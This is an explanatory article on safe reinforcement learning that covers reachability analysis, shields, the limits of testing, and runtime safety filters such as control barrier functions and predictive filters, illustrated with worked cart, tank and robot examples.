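*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a game in which one player steers away from the failure set and the other steers towards it. The second player sees the first player's move before replying. This is because a guarantee has to cover the worst possible gust for whatever the pilot chose, even though wind does not respond to the pilot's decisions. In the paper's example of two aircraft, the failure set contains every state in which the planes are less than five miles apart horizontally, and the analysis for one pilot treats the other plane's manoeuvres as the disturbance.

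In continuous time, the formula becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which is why the method is usually called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The solution also provides a controller, because the action that achieves the maximum is the best one for staying safe.

### What a conformant model buys

In the earlier conformant model, the cart brakes at anything between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s². The worst case is 1.8, so the safe set shrinks to the states where $d > v^2/3.6$. At 4 m/s, the cart now needs 4.44 metres to stop instead of 4. It could usually stop within 4.2 metres, but the analysis excludes that state because stopping in time isn't guaranteed.

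Krasowski and colleagues require that a verification method never approve an unsafe action, but they allow it to reject some safe ones.

An error in the other direction removes the guarantee. On the wet track, where the brakes slow the cart at only 1.7 metres per second squared, a cart travelling at 4 metres per second, 4.5 metres from the wall, is inside the computed safe set but hits the wall at about 0.8 metres per second.

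An engineer who worries about rain can allow for weaker brakes, but this costs room. If the assumed minimum is 1 m/s², the cart has to start braking 8 metres from the wall. Choosing the bounds is therefore a judgement about which conditions the machine will meet. (What to do when nobody can set reliable bounds is a separate problem, taken up later.)

### Why exact computation stops at about six dimensions

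A grid covers every combination of the state variables, so its size grows exponentially with their number. With 101 points for each variable, the cart's two variables need $101^2$, or about 10,000 points. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, calculates that six variables need more than $10^{12}$ points and several terabytes of memory. A drone model that includes position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation has twelve variables and would need about $10^{24}$ points.

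The practical limit on the number of dimensions has risen slowly. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016) put it at about five. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, reached six with more efficient software, and considered that the limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Using all of that memory for a single set of values, at four bytes each, would allow about 45 points per variable in six dimensions and 26 in seven. With 26 points, a position in a 10-metre room is accurate only to about 40 centimetres.

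Faster hardware has also cut the time this analysis takes. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) solves a four-dimensional pursuit problem with 31 points per variable in 16 milliseconds on a single graphics processor. Earlier robotics work spent minutes to hours on each case and then used the result as a fixed table. A robot that can redo the analysis many times a second could update its safe set when the wind rises or the floor gets slippery. But refining the grid to 51 points raises the time to 0.22 seconds, which is too slow for a controller that acts 30 times a second. Weekly and Bayen state that the exponential growth is unchanged.

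Engineers can split some larger systems into parts, analyse each part separately and combine the results. For example, a drone's motion from left to right may depend only weakly on its motion up and down. Bansal and colleagues report using this method to find exact solutions for a ten-dimensional model of a hovering drone. Where the parts do affect each other, engineers can treat that influence as a disturbance. The result is still safe, but it allows the drone less room than it could safely use.

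According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), another approach, the predictive safety filter, needs much less computation because it does not require a large safe set. Before each action, the filter searches for a short backup path to a small set of states that engineers have already shown to be safe, such as those in which a robot is standing still.

### What neural networks gain and lose

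A neural network can store an approximation of $V$ without a grid. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trained a network to satisfy the reachability equation and applied it to a nine-dimensional problem with several vehicles and a ten-dimensional one with a narrow passage. The computation required depends on how complicated the boundary of the safe set is, not directly on the number of dimensions.

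Other methods learn $V$ from experience by reinforcement learning, and so do not need the equations of motion. They run into a technical difficulty. Learning algorithms rely on each update bringing the estimates closer to the right answer, and *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that the safety formula lacks this property. The standard remedy, introduced by Fisac and colleagues in 2019, adds a discount factor. In the form that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, but without disturbances or chance, the formula becomes

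$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_{a} V(s') \Big\}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original value. A lower $\gamma$ gives more weight to the present margin, which can hide a coming crash. For example, with the one-second steps used above, the cart at 3 metres and 4 metres per second has a value of −0.51 at $\gamma = 0.9$, which correctly indicates that it can no longer avoid a crash. At $\gamma = 0.7$ the value is +0.41, so a filter that relied on it would let the cart continue.

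These methods can handle systems too large for any grid. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists results on systems with up to 112 state variables, many of them readings from a laser scanner. But five of the seven model-free methods it lists do not allow for disturbances, so they solve an easier problem than the grid methods do.

The main drawback of using a network instead of a grid is that the proof of safety is lost. A grid solution also has errors, but they shrink predictably as the grid gets finer. A network may be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in one small region of the state space, which is enough to cause a crash. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) calculates a bound on the network's error that holds with high probability. If the bound were half a metre, an engineer could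 treat a state as safe only if its predicted margin was above half a metre. This gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a hard one.

### Shields as the solution to a game

Rules about sequences of events, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds", are awkward to express as a distance from failure. For these, Alshiekh and colleagues compute a *shield* from a formal rule and a simplified model with a finite number of states.

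Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Nobody has told it how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so it has to learn that by trial and error. The engineers know the following about the water:

- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second.
- Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed.

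The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The shield comes from solving a game. The controller chooses whether the valve is open or closed, and the environment chooses any flows within the stated ranges. The controller loses if a rule is ever broken. To find the states from which it can always win, the algorithm starts with all states that break no rule, $W_0$, and repeatedly removes those that offer no safe move:

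$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some action leads into } W_k \text{ whatever the environment does} \,\}.$$

When no more states can be removed, those that remain are the *winning region*. This is the same backward calculation as before, except that it labels each state "safe" or "unsafe" instead of giving it a margin.

For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the solution never opens the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This is easy to check by hand. The valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. From 93 litres the tank reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, which the rule forbids. Once the valve has opened because the water is low, it has to stay open until the level is at least 4 litres, because if it closed at 3, the tank could be empty three seconds later.

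An agent that learned from penalties would have to overfill the tank to learn its upper limit. An agent with the shield can start learning about energy use immediately. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation under the model, so the agent keeps as much freedom as the engineers' knowledge permits.

The model leaves out temperature and energy because the safety rule does not depend on them. A shield's main advantage over a full simulation is that such details add nothing to the work of computing it, which depends on the rule and the simplified model. Details that do affect safety can multiply the number of states. Five such tanks with separate valves need five small shields, but if they all draw on one pump, they may need a single game with up to $602^5$, or about 80 trillion, states.

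The simplified model also has to be conformant, meaning that it must allow for everything the real environment can do. If a pipe bursts and water flows out at 3 litres a second, faster than the model allows, the tank may run dry even though the shield is working as designed. The construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield guarantees safety only while the environment behaves as the model describes.

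### Why not just test the finished agent?

Analysis takes effort and expertise, so it is fair to ask whether a long record of safe operation would do instead. If a cart crashes with probability $p$ on each trip, and trips are independent, the chance of $n$ trips without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

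$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that the cart crashes at most once in a million trips therefore takes about 3 million trips without a crash, which is nearly six years at one trip a minute, day and night. If the cart crashes once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trips.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours this way would take 3 billion hours of operation, or more than 340,000 years for a single machine. Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with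 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour.

Test results apply only to the policy that produced them, and each update to a learning agent creates a new policy. Strictly speaking, an agent that keeps learning after its 3 million trips has no test record for its current policy. But a safe set is a property of the cart and the track, so it remains valid however often the policy changes.

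Defenders of testing can fairly reply that tests can concentrate on the dangerous cases. Suppose that the cart can crash only on a wet track, and that one trip in a thousand is wet. Then 3,000 clean trips on a wet track show that it crashes at most once in a thousand wet trips, or once in a million trips overall. This takes 3,000 trips instead of 3 million, but it relies on testers already knowing that dry tracks are harmless.

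Earlier evidence can also greatly reduce the number of clean trips needed. Suppose an assessor is already 90 per cent sure that the cart never crashes, and thinks that otherwise it crashes once in a million trips. About 750,000 clean trips would make this assessor 95 per cent sure that it never crashes. The initial 90 per cent needs evidence of its own, and an analysis of the brakes is an obvious source.

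Simulation lets a fleet run millions of trips overnight, but the result then depends on the simulator, much as a proof depends on its model. Bansal and colleagues add that verification has to account for all possible behaviours of a system, which most simulation-based methods cannot do because they only sample some of them.

Analysis needs tests too, which is the most serious objection to it. Someone has to establish that the brakes never fall below 1.8 m/s², and the same arithmetic applies. From 3,000 stops that all meet the figure, an engineer can conclude only that fewer than one stop in a thousand falls short. Analysis does not remove this statistical problem, but it makes the problem much easier to handle, because the engineer can measure a quantity instead of waiting for an accident. If the weakest of 3,000 stops reached 1.9, an assumed minimum of 1.5 leaves a margin that a count of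 crashes would not reveal. The engineer can also measure braking on an empty track, where a stop that falls short damages nothing.

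## How is each action checked while the agent runs?

Knowing the safe set does not by itself keep the cart off the wall. A safety filter has to sit between the agent and the motor and compare every action with that knowledge, in a loop:

1. The agent observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts where that action could take the system.
3. If every predicted state is safe, the filter passes the action on. Otherwise it changes it.
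4. The machine carries out the action, and the agent learns from the new state and the reward.

The filter checks each action together with the current state, because an action that is harmless in one state can be fatal in another. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) calls the set of acceptable state-action pairs a feasible zone.

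Suppose the cart's agent chooses an action every half-second and proposes to speed up at 2 m/s². If the cart is moving at 4 metres per second, in the next half-second it will cover

$$4 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 2.25 \text{ metres}$$

and reach 5 metres per second, from which it needs 6.25 metres to stop. Starting 10 metres from the wall, it will have 7.75 metres left, so the filter allows the action. Starting at 7 metres, it will have only 4.75 left, so the filter refuses. The cart is still safe at that moment, since it could stop within 4 metres, but it would not be safe after the action.

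One step of prediction is enough here because the safe set already accounts for everything after it.

A filter that relies on a conformant model has to check a range of outcomes. If the motor and the brakes can both deliver anything between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s², the worst case is strong acceleration followed by weak braking. Starting 10 metres from the wall, the cart would then be 7.725 metres away and moving at 5.1 metres per second, and it would need 7.225 metres to stop. The filter still allows the action because the cart would stop half a metre short of the wall. A distance sensor that can be wrong by 0.6 metres would use up that margin. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require proof that the sensing system is accurate to within known bounds.

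### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they handle unsafe actions. In the formulas below, $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ passes the check in state $s$, and 0 otherwise.

*Replacement* swaps a refused action for one known to be safe:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

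The substitute $\psi(s)$ can come from a fallback policy, which makes the cart at 7 metres brake at full strength even though the agent chose to speed up. It can also be picked at random from the safe actions. Replacement works with both discrete and continuous actions, and with a fallback policy it needs only one safe action per state.

*Projection* picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed:

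$$a_{\text{executed}} = \arg\min_{\hat a} \lVert \hat a - a \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1.$$

At 7 metres, the filter allows an acceleration of up to about 0.85 m/s², so it lowers the proposed 2 m/s² to that limit. Projection suits continuous actions such as accelerations and torques. Discrete actions often have no meaningful distance between them, so the closest safe action may be undefined.

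However, projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe set. After that half-second, the cart is 4.9 metres from the wall and needs all 4.9 metres to stop, so its only safe action is full braking. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that the range of safe actions shrank quickly in this way when an agent proposed several unsafe actions in a row.

*Masking* removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. For discrete actions, it sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest:

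$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the cart can only brake, coast or speed up, and at 7 metres its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Coasting is still safe there but speeding up is not, so the probabilities become 0.25, 0.75 and 0.

Masking is much harder with continuous actions because the filter has to describe the whole range of safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for this and proposed one that rescales the agent's full range of actions to fit the safe range. It requires both ranges to have the same centre. For the cart at 7 metres, the safe accelerations run from −2 to 0.85, but the largest safe range centred on zero runs from −0.85 to 0.85, which excludes hard braking. At the edge of the safe set, where only full braking is safe, no such range exists.

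The method also affects what the agent explores. With projection, the agent gathers a disproportionate amount of data on the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, while random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly over the safe actions.

### Control barrier functions

The half-second check leaves the cart's agent free until late and then restricts it sharply. A *control barrier function* tightens the limit gradually. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the cart, we can use

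$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{4},$$

the gap that would remain if the cart braked to a stop now. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) limit how fast $h$ may fall. The simplest form of their condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a gap of 3 metres may shrink at up to 3 metres per second, a gap of 0.1 metres at up to 0.1, and a gap of zero not at all. The gap can therefore shrink at most exponentially, and it never reaches zero in finite time.

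This condition limits the acceleration $a$. The distance falls at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $a$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{va}{2} \ge -h \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le \frac{2h}{v} - 2.$$

At 7 metres and 4 metres per second, $h$ is 3 and the limit is −0.5 m/s², so the cart must already brake gently. At 10 metres and the same speed, $h$ is 6 and the limit is +1 m/s². The table compares the highest acceleration each method allows at 4 metres per second.

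| Distance from the wall | Half-second look-ahead | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | +2 | +2 |
| 10 m | +2 | +1 |
| 8 m | +1.6 | 0 |
| 7 m | +0.85 | −0.5 |
| 5 m | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| 4 m | −2 | −2 |

Both methods keep the cart in the same safe set and require full braking at its edge. The barrier function intervenes earlier, which avoids the sudden switch but makes the trip slower. A larger $\alpha$ makes the barrier function more permissive. With $\alpha = 2$, the limit at 7 metres rises from −0.5 to +1.

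Ames and colleagues chose this form of the condition to avoid problems with two older forms. Some earlier methods never let $h$ fall, so the cart would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall. Others imposed a condition only at the boundary, which makes the controller switch abruptly and can make it alternate rapidly between actions.

For a machine with several motors, the filter finds the closest acceptable action $u$ to the proposed $u_{\text{prop}}$:

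$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

Here $f$ describes how the state $x$ changes without any action, and $g$ describes the effect of the action. Because the action enters the constraint linearly, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve fast. Ames and colleagues note that controllers built on quadratic programs have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

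Speed matters because the condition applies at every instant, but a computer holds each action for some time. If the cart at 10 metres holds +1 for half a second, its gap falls to 2.8 metres, below the 3.6 metres the condition allows.

Finding $h$ is the difficult part. Ames and colleagues simulated a car set to cruise at 22 metres per second while staying at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Their first barrier function kept the distance but ignored limits on braking and engine force, and the car exceeded the usual comfort limits. They then derived functions that account for those limits. Their function for keeping a car in its lane has the same form as the cart's. It is the sideways room left minus the distance needed to stop the sideways drift. Krasowski and colleagues warn that barrier functions are hard to find when obstacles move, and that the computation can grow exponentially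 with the number of state variables.

### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive safety filter, which needs only a small safe set, makes up for this by planning further ahead. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe a filter that solves the following problem at each step:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0 - u_{\text{prop}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in X,\;\; x_N \in S,$$

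where $f$ now predicts the next state from the current state and action, $X$ is the set of permitted states, and $S$ is the small set already known to be safe. The filter looks for a plan of $N$ actions that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposal, breaks no rule on the way and ends in $S$. It then carries out the first action and keeps the rest as a backup.

Let $S$ be the states in which the cart stands still, and let a plan have six half-second steps. The cart is 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s when the agent proposes to speed up at 2 m/s². The filter finds a plan that speeds up for one step and then brakes for five. This plan stops the cart 1.5 metres from the wall, so the filter allows the action.

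Half a second later, the cart is at 7.75 metres, moving at 5 metres per second, and the agent proposes to speed up again. No safe plan starts with speeding up, but the five braking steps from the old plan are still safe. The filter therefore always has a safe option, and it can look for another that is closer to the agent's proposal. Here it can brake at about 0.75 m/s² instead of 2 m/s².

If the filter can't find a new plan of full length, it looks for one that is a step shorter. The rest of the old plan is always a solution if the model is exact. If the filter keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the system eventually reaches $S$, where a simple known controller takes over.

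The length of the plan limits what the agent can do. With a six-step plan, the cart can never exceed 5 metres per second, even on an empty track a kilometre long, because it could not plan a complete stop from any higher speed. A longer plan raises the limit but takes longer to compute.

Real systems drift from their plans, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits for later steps. They also keep plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging down to pointing up. Its motor was weak, and its limit was 185 degrees, only 5 degrees past upright. The filter tightened the limits by 2 per cent one step ahead and, by their formula, about 38 per cent 20 steps ahead.

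The model began with a little data from around the hanging position and improved after each episode. After eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, the agent had learned to swing the pendulum up without breaking the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits. The safety guarantee is probabilistic and depends on a valid bound on the model's error.

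A small deviation from the model can still push the system into a state where the filter finds no plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution. That solution steers the system back towards states where the original filter works, unless a crash is already unavoidable.

### Deriving conditions on actions

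A filter can also work out in advance which conditions an action must meet, instead of predicting the result of each candidate. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2023) introduced SPICE, a method that does this using weakest preconditions, a technique from program verification. The *weakest precondition* of a requirement on a program's output is the least restrictive condition on its input that guarantees the requirement. If a program adds 1 to $x$ and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is $x > -1$. SPICE treats a model of the environment as the program and the agent's next few actions as part of the input.

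One of Anderson and colleagues' examples is a car with a speed limit of 1. Its speed changes by the rule

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.1\,a_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad -0.01 \le \varepsilon_t \le 0.01,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The car is moving at 0.9 and must stay within the limit for two steps. SPICE starts from the requirements $v_1 \le 1$ and $v_2 \le 1$, replaces each speed with the formula that produces it, and assumes the worst noise. This leaves two conditions on the accelerations:

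$$0.91 + 0.1\,a_0 \le 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.92 + 0.1\,a_0 + 0.1\,a_1 \le 1.$$

If the agent proposes $a_0 = 1$, the action breaks the first condition. The closest acceptable value is 0.9 if the car can brake slightly on the next step, or 0.8 if it cannot brake. The conditions are still linear with more variables. SPICE finds the closest acceptable action by solving a quadratic program, so the method is a form of projection.

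SPICE learns a model from data and approximates it as linear around the current state. Its safety guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. If the model's error exceeds the assumed bound with probability $\delta$ at each step, the agent is still safe after $i$ steps of the planning horizon with probability at least $(1-\delta)^i$. With $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 95 per cent after five steps. During the first round of exploration, SPICE has no model yet, so the agent acts unfiltered.

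Anderson and colleagues counted violations during training on ten simulated tasks. They compared SPICE with CPO and with a version of their own system that used Bharadhwaj and colleagues' learned safety critic as the filter. On average, SPICE had 89 per cent fewer violations than CPO and 73 per cent fewer than the critic. These averages are geometric means of the ratios on each task, so two tasks with extreme ratios influence them heavily. SPICE had 6 violations to the critic's 2,389 on one of these tasks, and 2 to the critic's 124 on the other. Over all ten tasks, SPICE had 4,607 violations in total, 44 per cent fewer than the critic's 8,181 and 66 per cent fewer than CPO's 13,727.

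SPICE did worse than the critic on three tasks, in some cases only slightly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear model was too crude for these tasks, or that the danger lay beyond the few steps SPICE looks ahead. A critic can learn to recognise more distant danger.

### A direct comparison

The methods described so far were tested in separate experiments with different models and tasks. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking using the same safe set. One task was to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, a drone that could move only in a vertical plane had to hover at a point despite random disturbances. They trained agents using PPO with continuous and with discrete actions, and using three algorithms that reuse stored experience (TD3, SAC and DQN). They ran each combination with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on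 the drone.

No agent with a filter violated the safety rule, in training or afterwards. This confirms that the filters worked as designed, but it does not test the model, because the simulated disturbances stayed within the assumed bounds. The unfiltered agents violated the rule during training on both tasks. In 30 test flights after training, unfiltered continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent. Unfiltered discrete PPO had no violations in these flights, so an agent could learn to fly the drone safely without a filter, but only after violating the rule in training.

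The methods differed little on the pendulum task, since most agents learned to balance it almost perfectly. The table shows the average reward in the drone test flights (closer to zero is better) and, in brackets, how often the filter changed an action. "Replacement" means that the filter substituted a random safe action. "With penalty" means that the agent lost reward in training whenever the filter intervened.

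| Algorithm | Replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |

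Replacement did best on average, with a mean of −0.18 against −0.24 for projection. On the drone, masking was the best of the three with TD3, at −0.16, and the worst with continuous PPO, at −0.43. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between flights, where standard deviations reached 0.16, so the ranking could easily change on another task.

Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a barrier function or predictive controller already exists. Projection was the most complicated method to implement, and small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, so it needed a fallback. They recommend masking for discrete actions, where it is easy to add and performed well.

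### What should the agent learn from a changed action?

When a filter changes an action, the agent's record of that step could contain either the action it proposed or the one the machine carried out. For example, if the cart's agent proposes +2 at 7 metres and the filter brakes instead, the record could contain either +2 or the braking action.

If the record contains "+2", the agent learns that proposing +2 near the wall leads to a slower but harmless trip. This accurately describes the cart with its filter, but gives the agent little reason to stop making unsafe proposals. Recording "−2" describes the cart's motion correctly, but attributes to the agent an action it did not choose. This can distort PPO's updates, which assume that the latest data come from the current policy. Algorithms that learn from stored experience are less affected because they already use actions from older policies.

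The drone results fit this explanation. With replacement and continuous PPO, the filter intervened on 23 per cent of steps in the test flights when the agent had learned from its proposed actions, and on 86 per cent when it had learned from the executed ones. With discrete PPO, the figures were 2 and 82 per cent. With SAC, they were 5 per cent either way.

Recording the proposed action and penalising each intervention worked best on average for both replacement and projection. Most of the benefit in the table comes from a few combinations, especially PPO with replacement and discrete PPO with projection. For the latter, the share of changed actions fell from 46 to 2 per cent.

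This works like the penalties in ordinary safe reinforcement learning, except that the agent is penalised for proposing an unsafe action instead of for having an accident, so it can learn to avoid the wall without hitting it. A small constant penalty was enough in these experiments, but Krasowski and colleagues caution that other tasks may need careful tuning, or that the agent may exploit the penalised reward. Their fourth option, recording both actions whenever the filter intervenes, helped with projection but made replacement worse.

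### Time to compute

The check has to finish before the action is due. A cart moving at 4 metres per second travels 40 centimetres while its filter takes a tenth of a second to check an action, so the safety margin has to include that distance.

If states and actions are discrete, engineers can compute the safe actions for every state before the agent starts, and the filter only has to look them up. Continuous states usually require a calculation at each step, and the computing time depends on how much information the filter needs. A fallback policy supplies one safe action, regardless of how many the agent can choose from. Masking has to check every action, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of actions. The computing time for a quadratic program grows polynomially with the program's size.

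Predictive filters solve a larger problem because they optimise a whole plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger solved this problem in real time for a pendulum with two state variables, using plans of 20 steps. Krasowski and colleagues report that, for fast machines, predictive control with guarantees against disturbances is often limited to linear models.

Slow checks also delay training, which needs many thousands of steps. Anderson and colleagues had to exclude one competing model-based method from their comparison because it averaged only 162 episodes in two days.

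## Do safety checks make the agent worse at its task?

A filter that blocks dangerous actions may also block useful ones, and many researchers expect this to reduce the agent's reward. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) warned in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that projecting actions onto a safe set can disrupt learning and leave the agent with a safe policy that is not the best safe policy.

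For example, suppose a robot has learned to drive straight to its goal, and someone puts a pillar in the way. The robot can avoid the pillar by steering 10 degrees left or 15 degrees right, but the left route is a dead end. Projection picks the safe action closest to the robot's original choice, so the robot turns left. For algorithms that learn a value for each action, Gros and colleagues recommend skipping the projection and taking the safe action with the highest value.

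The agent may also keep proposing unsafe actions that the filter has to override. For example, the cart might be 7 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 metres per second. The agent always proposes to speed up, and the filter replaces every unsafe proposal with full braking. After the filter brakes for two half-second steps, the cart is 4 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second. Speeding up is now safe, so the filter allows it for one step, but then has to brake for three more. The cart stops half a metre from the wall after 3 seconds. If it had coasted for half a second and then braked steadily, it would have stopped at the same point in 2.75 seconds without lurching.

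Control engineers call this rapid switching *chattering*. According to *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), it can harm safety as well as performance. A filter's guarantee relies on a bound on the model's error, and that bound may not hold during chattering if engineers measured it under gentler conditions.

### Learning with the filter in place

The robot and the cart did badly because their policies didn't account for the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac, 2025) proves that an agent can train with a suitable filter without performing any worse at its task in the long run.

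They start from a *safety-critical* Markov decision process, which is an ordinary one with a failure set $F$ added. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward subject to

$$\Pr(s_t \notin F \text{ for every } t) = 1.$$

Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest safe set. An action is safe in state $s$ if every state it could lead to is in $\Omega^*$, and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of all such actions. A *perfect filter* $\varphi$ meets two conditions in every state of $\Omega^*$:

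- Whatever action $a$ the agent proposes, $\varphi(s,a)$ is in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.
- If $a$ is already safe, $\varphi(s,a) = a$.

The *filtered* decision process treats this filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes $a$, the environment responds to $\varphi(s,a)$, and the agent sees only the result. The theorem has three parts:

1. *Safe learning.* The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.
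2. *Convergence.* An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
3. *Optimality.* If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original process.

By definition, the agent starts in the safe set and every action it carries out keeps it there, so it never leaves. The existing convergence proofs still apply because a fixed environment combined with a fixed filter is itself a fixed environment.

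The third part depends on what the agent can do through the filter. It can carry out any safe action by proposing it, and it cannot carry out any other. Choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action:

$$\max_{a \in A}\big[r(s,\varphi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big] = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big].$$

The left side determines the optimal value in the filtered process, and the right side determines it in the original process. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, each has exactly one solution, so the two values are equal.

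The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. If the robot trains with the filter and the pillar in place, it can discover that steering 15 degrees right leads to the goal, and the filter will allow that action. A poor substitute may slow the robot's learning but does not limit what it can eventually learn.

The theorem compares the agent with the best *safe* policy, so an agent still has to give up any unsafe shortcut that would earn more reward. It also covers only the end result of training, not how fast an agent learns with a filter, which Oh and colleagues leave open.

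### When the filter is too cautious

The hardest assumption to meet is that the filter allows every safe action. Consider a warehouse robot with three states: at the dock, in a corridor, and at a shelf. It earns 1 for each step it spends at the shelf and nothing elsewhere. The corridor is 70 centimetres wide and the robot is 60, so it can get through without touching the sides. If it leaves the dock at once, it is in the corridor at step 1 and at the shelf from step 2 onwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is

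$$0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = \frac{0.81}{1-0.9} = 8.1.$$

Suppose the filter allows for a sensor error of 10 centimetres on each side, so it requires a corridor 80 centimetres wide. The robot can then never leave the dock, so every policy earns 0 and the robot loses the entire 8.1 however long it trains. It is still safe, and its learning algorithm still converges, but only to the best policy that the filter permits. If waiting at the dock earned 0.2 per step, the robot would get a return of 2 and lose 6.1.

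Excess caution can also barely slow the agent down. If the cart's brakes always deliver 2 m/s² but its filter assumes only 1.8, the cart has to brake earlier, which adds only about a tenth of a second to the trip when it stops from 4 m/s. The loss depends on whether the blocked actions would have led to a better result.

This puts the theorem in conflict with the usual way of building a safe filter. Engineers set the bounds of a conformant model generously, but any bound wider than the true one can make the filter reject safe actions, and a filter that does so is not perfect.

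Filters that check a random sample of plans can also be too cautious, because the sample may not include a safe plan even when one exists. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* limits how often this happens. If its filter intervenes, then with high probability only a small fraction of the plans it could have drawn were safe. But that small fraction may include the only way to the shelf. If one plan in 10,000 gets through the corridor and the filter draws 1,000 plans, it will miss the route about 90 per cent of the time.

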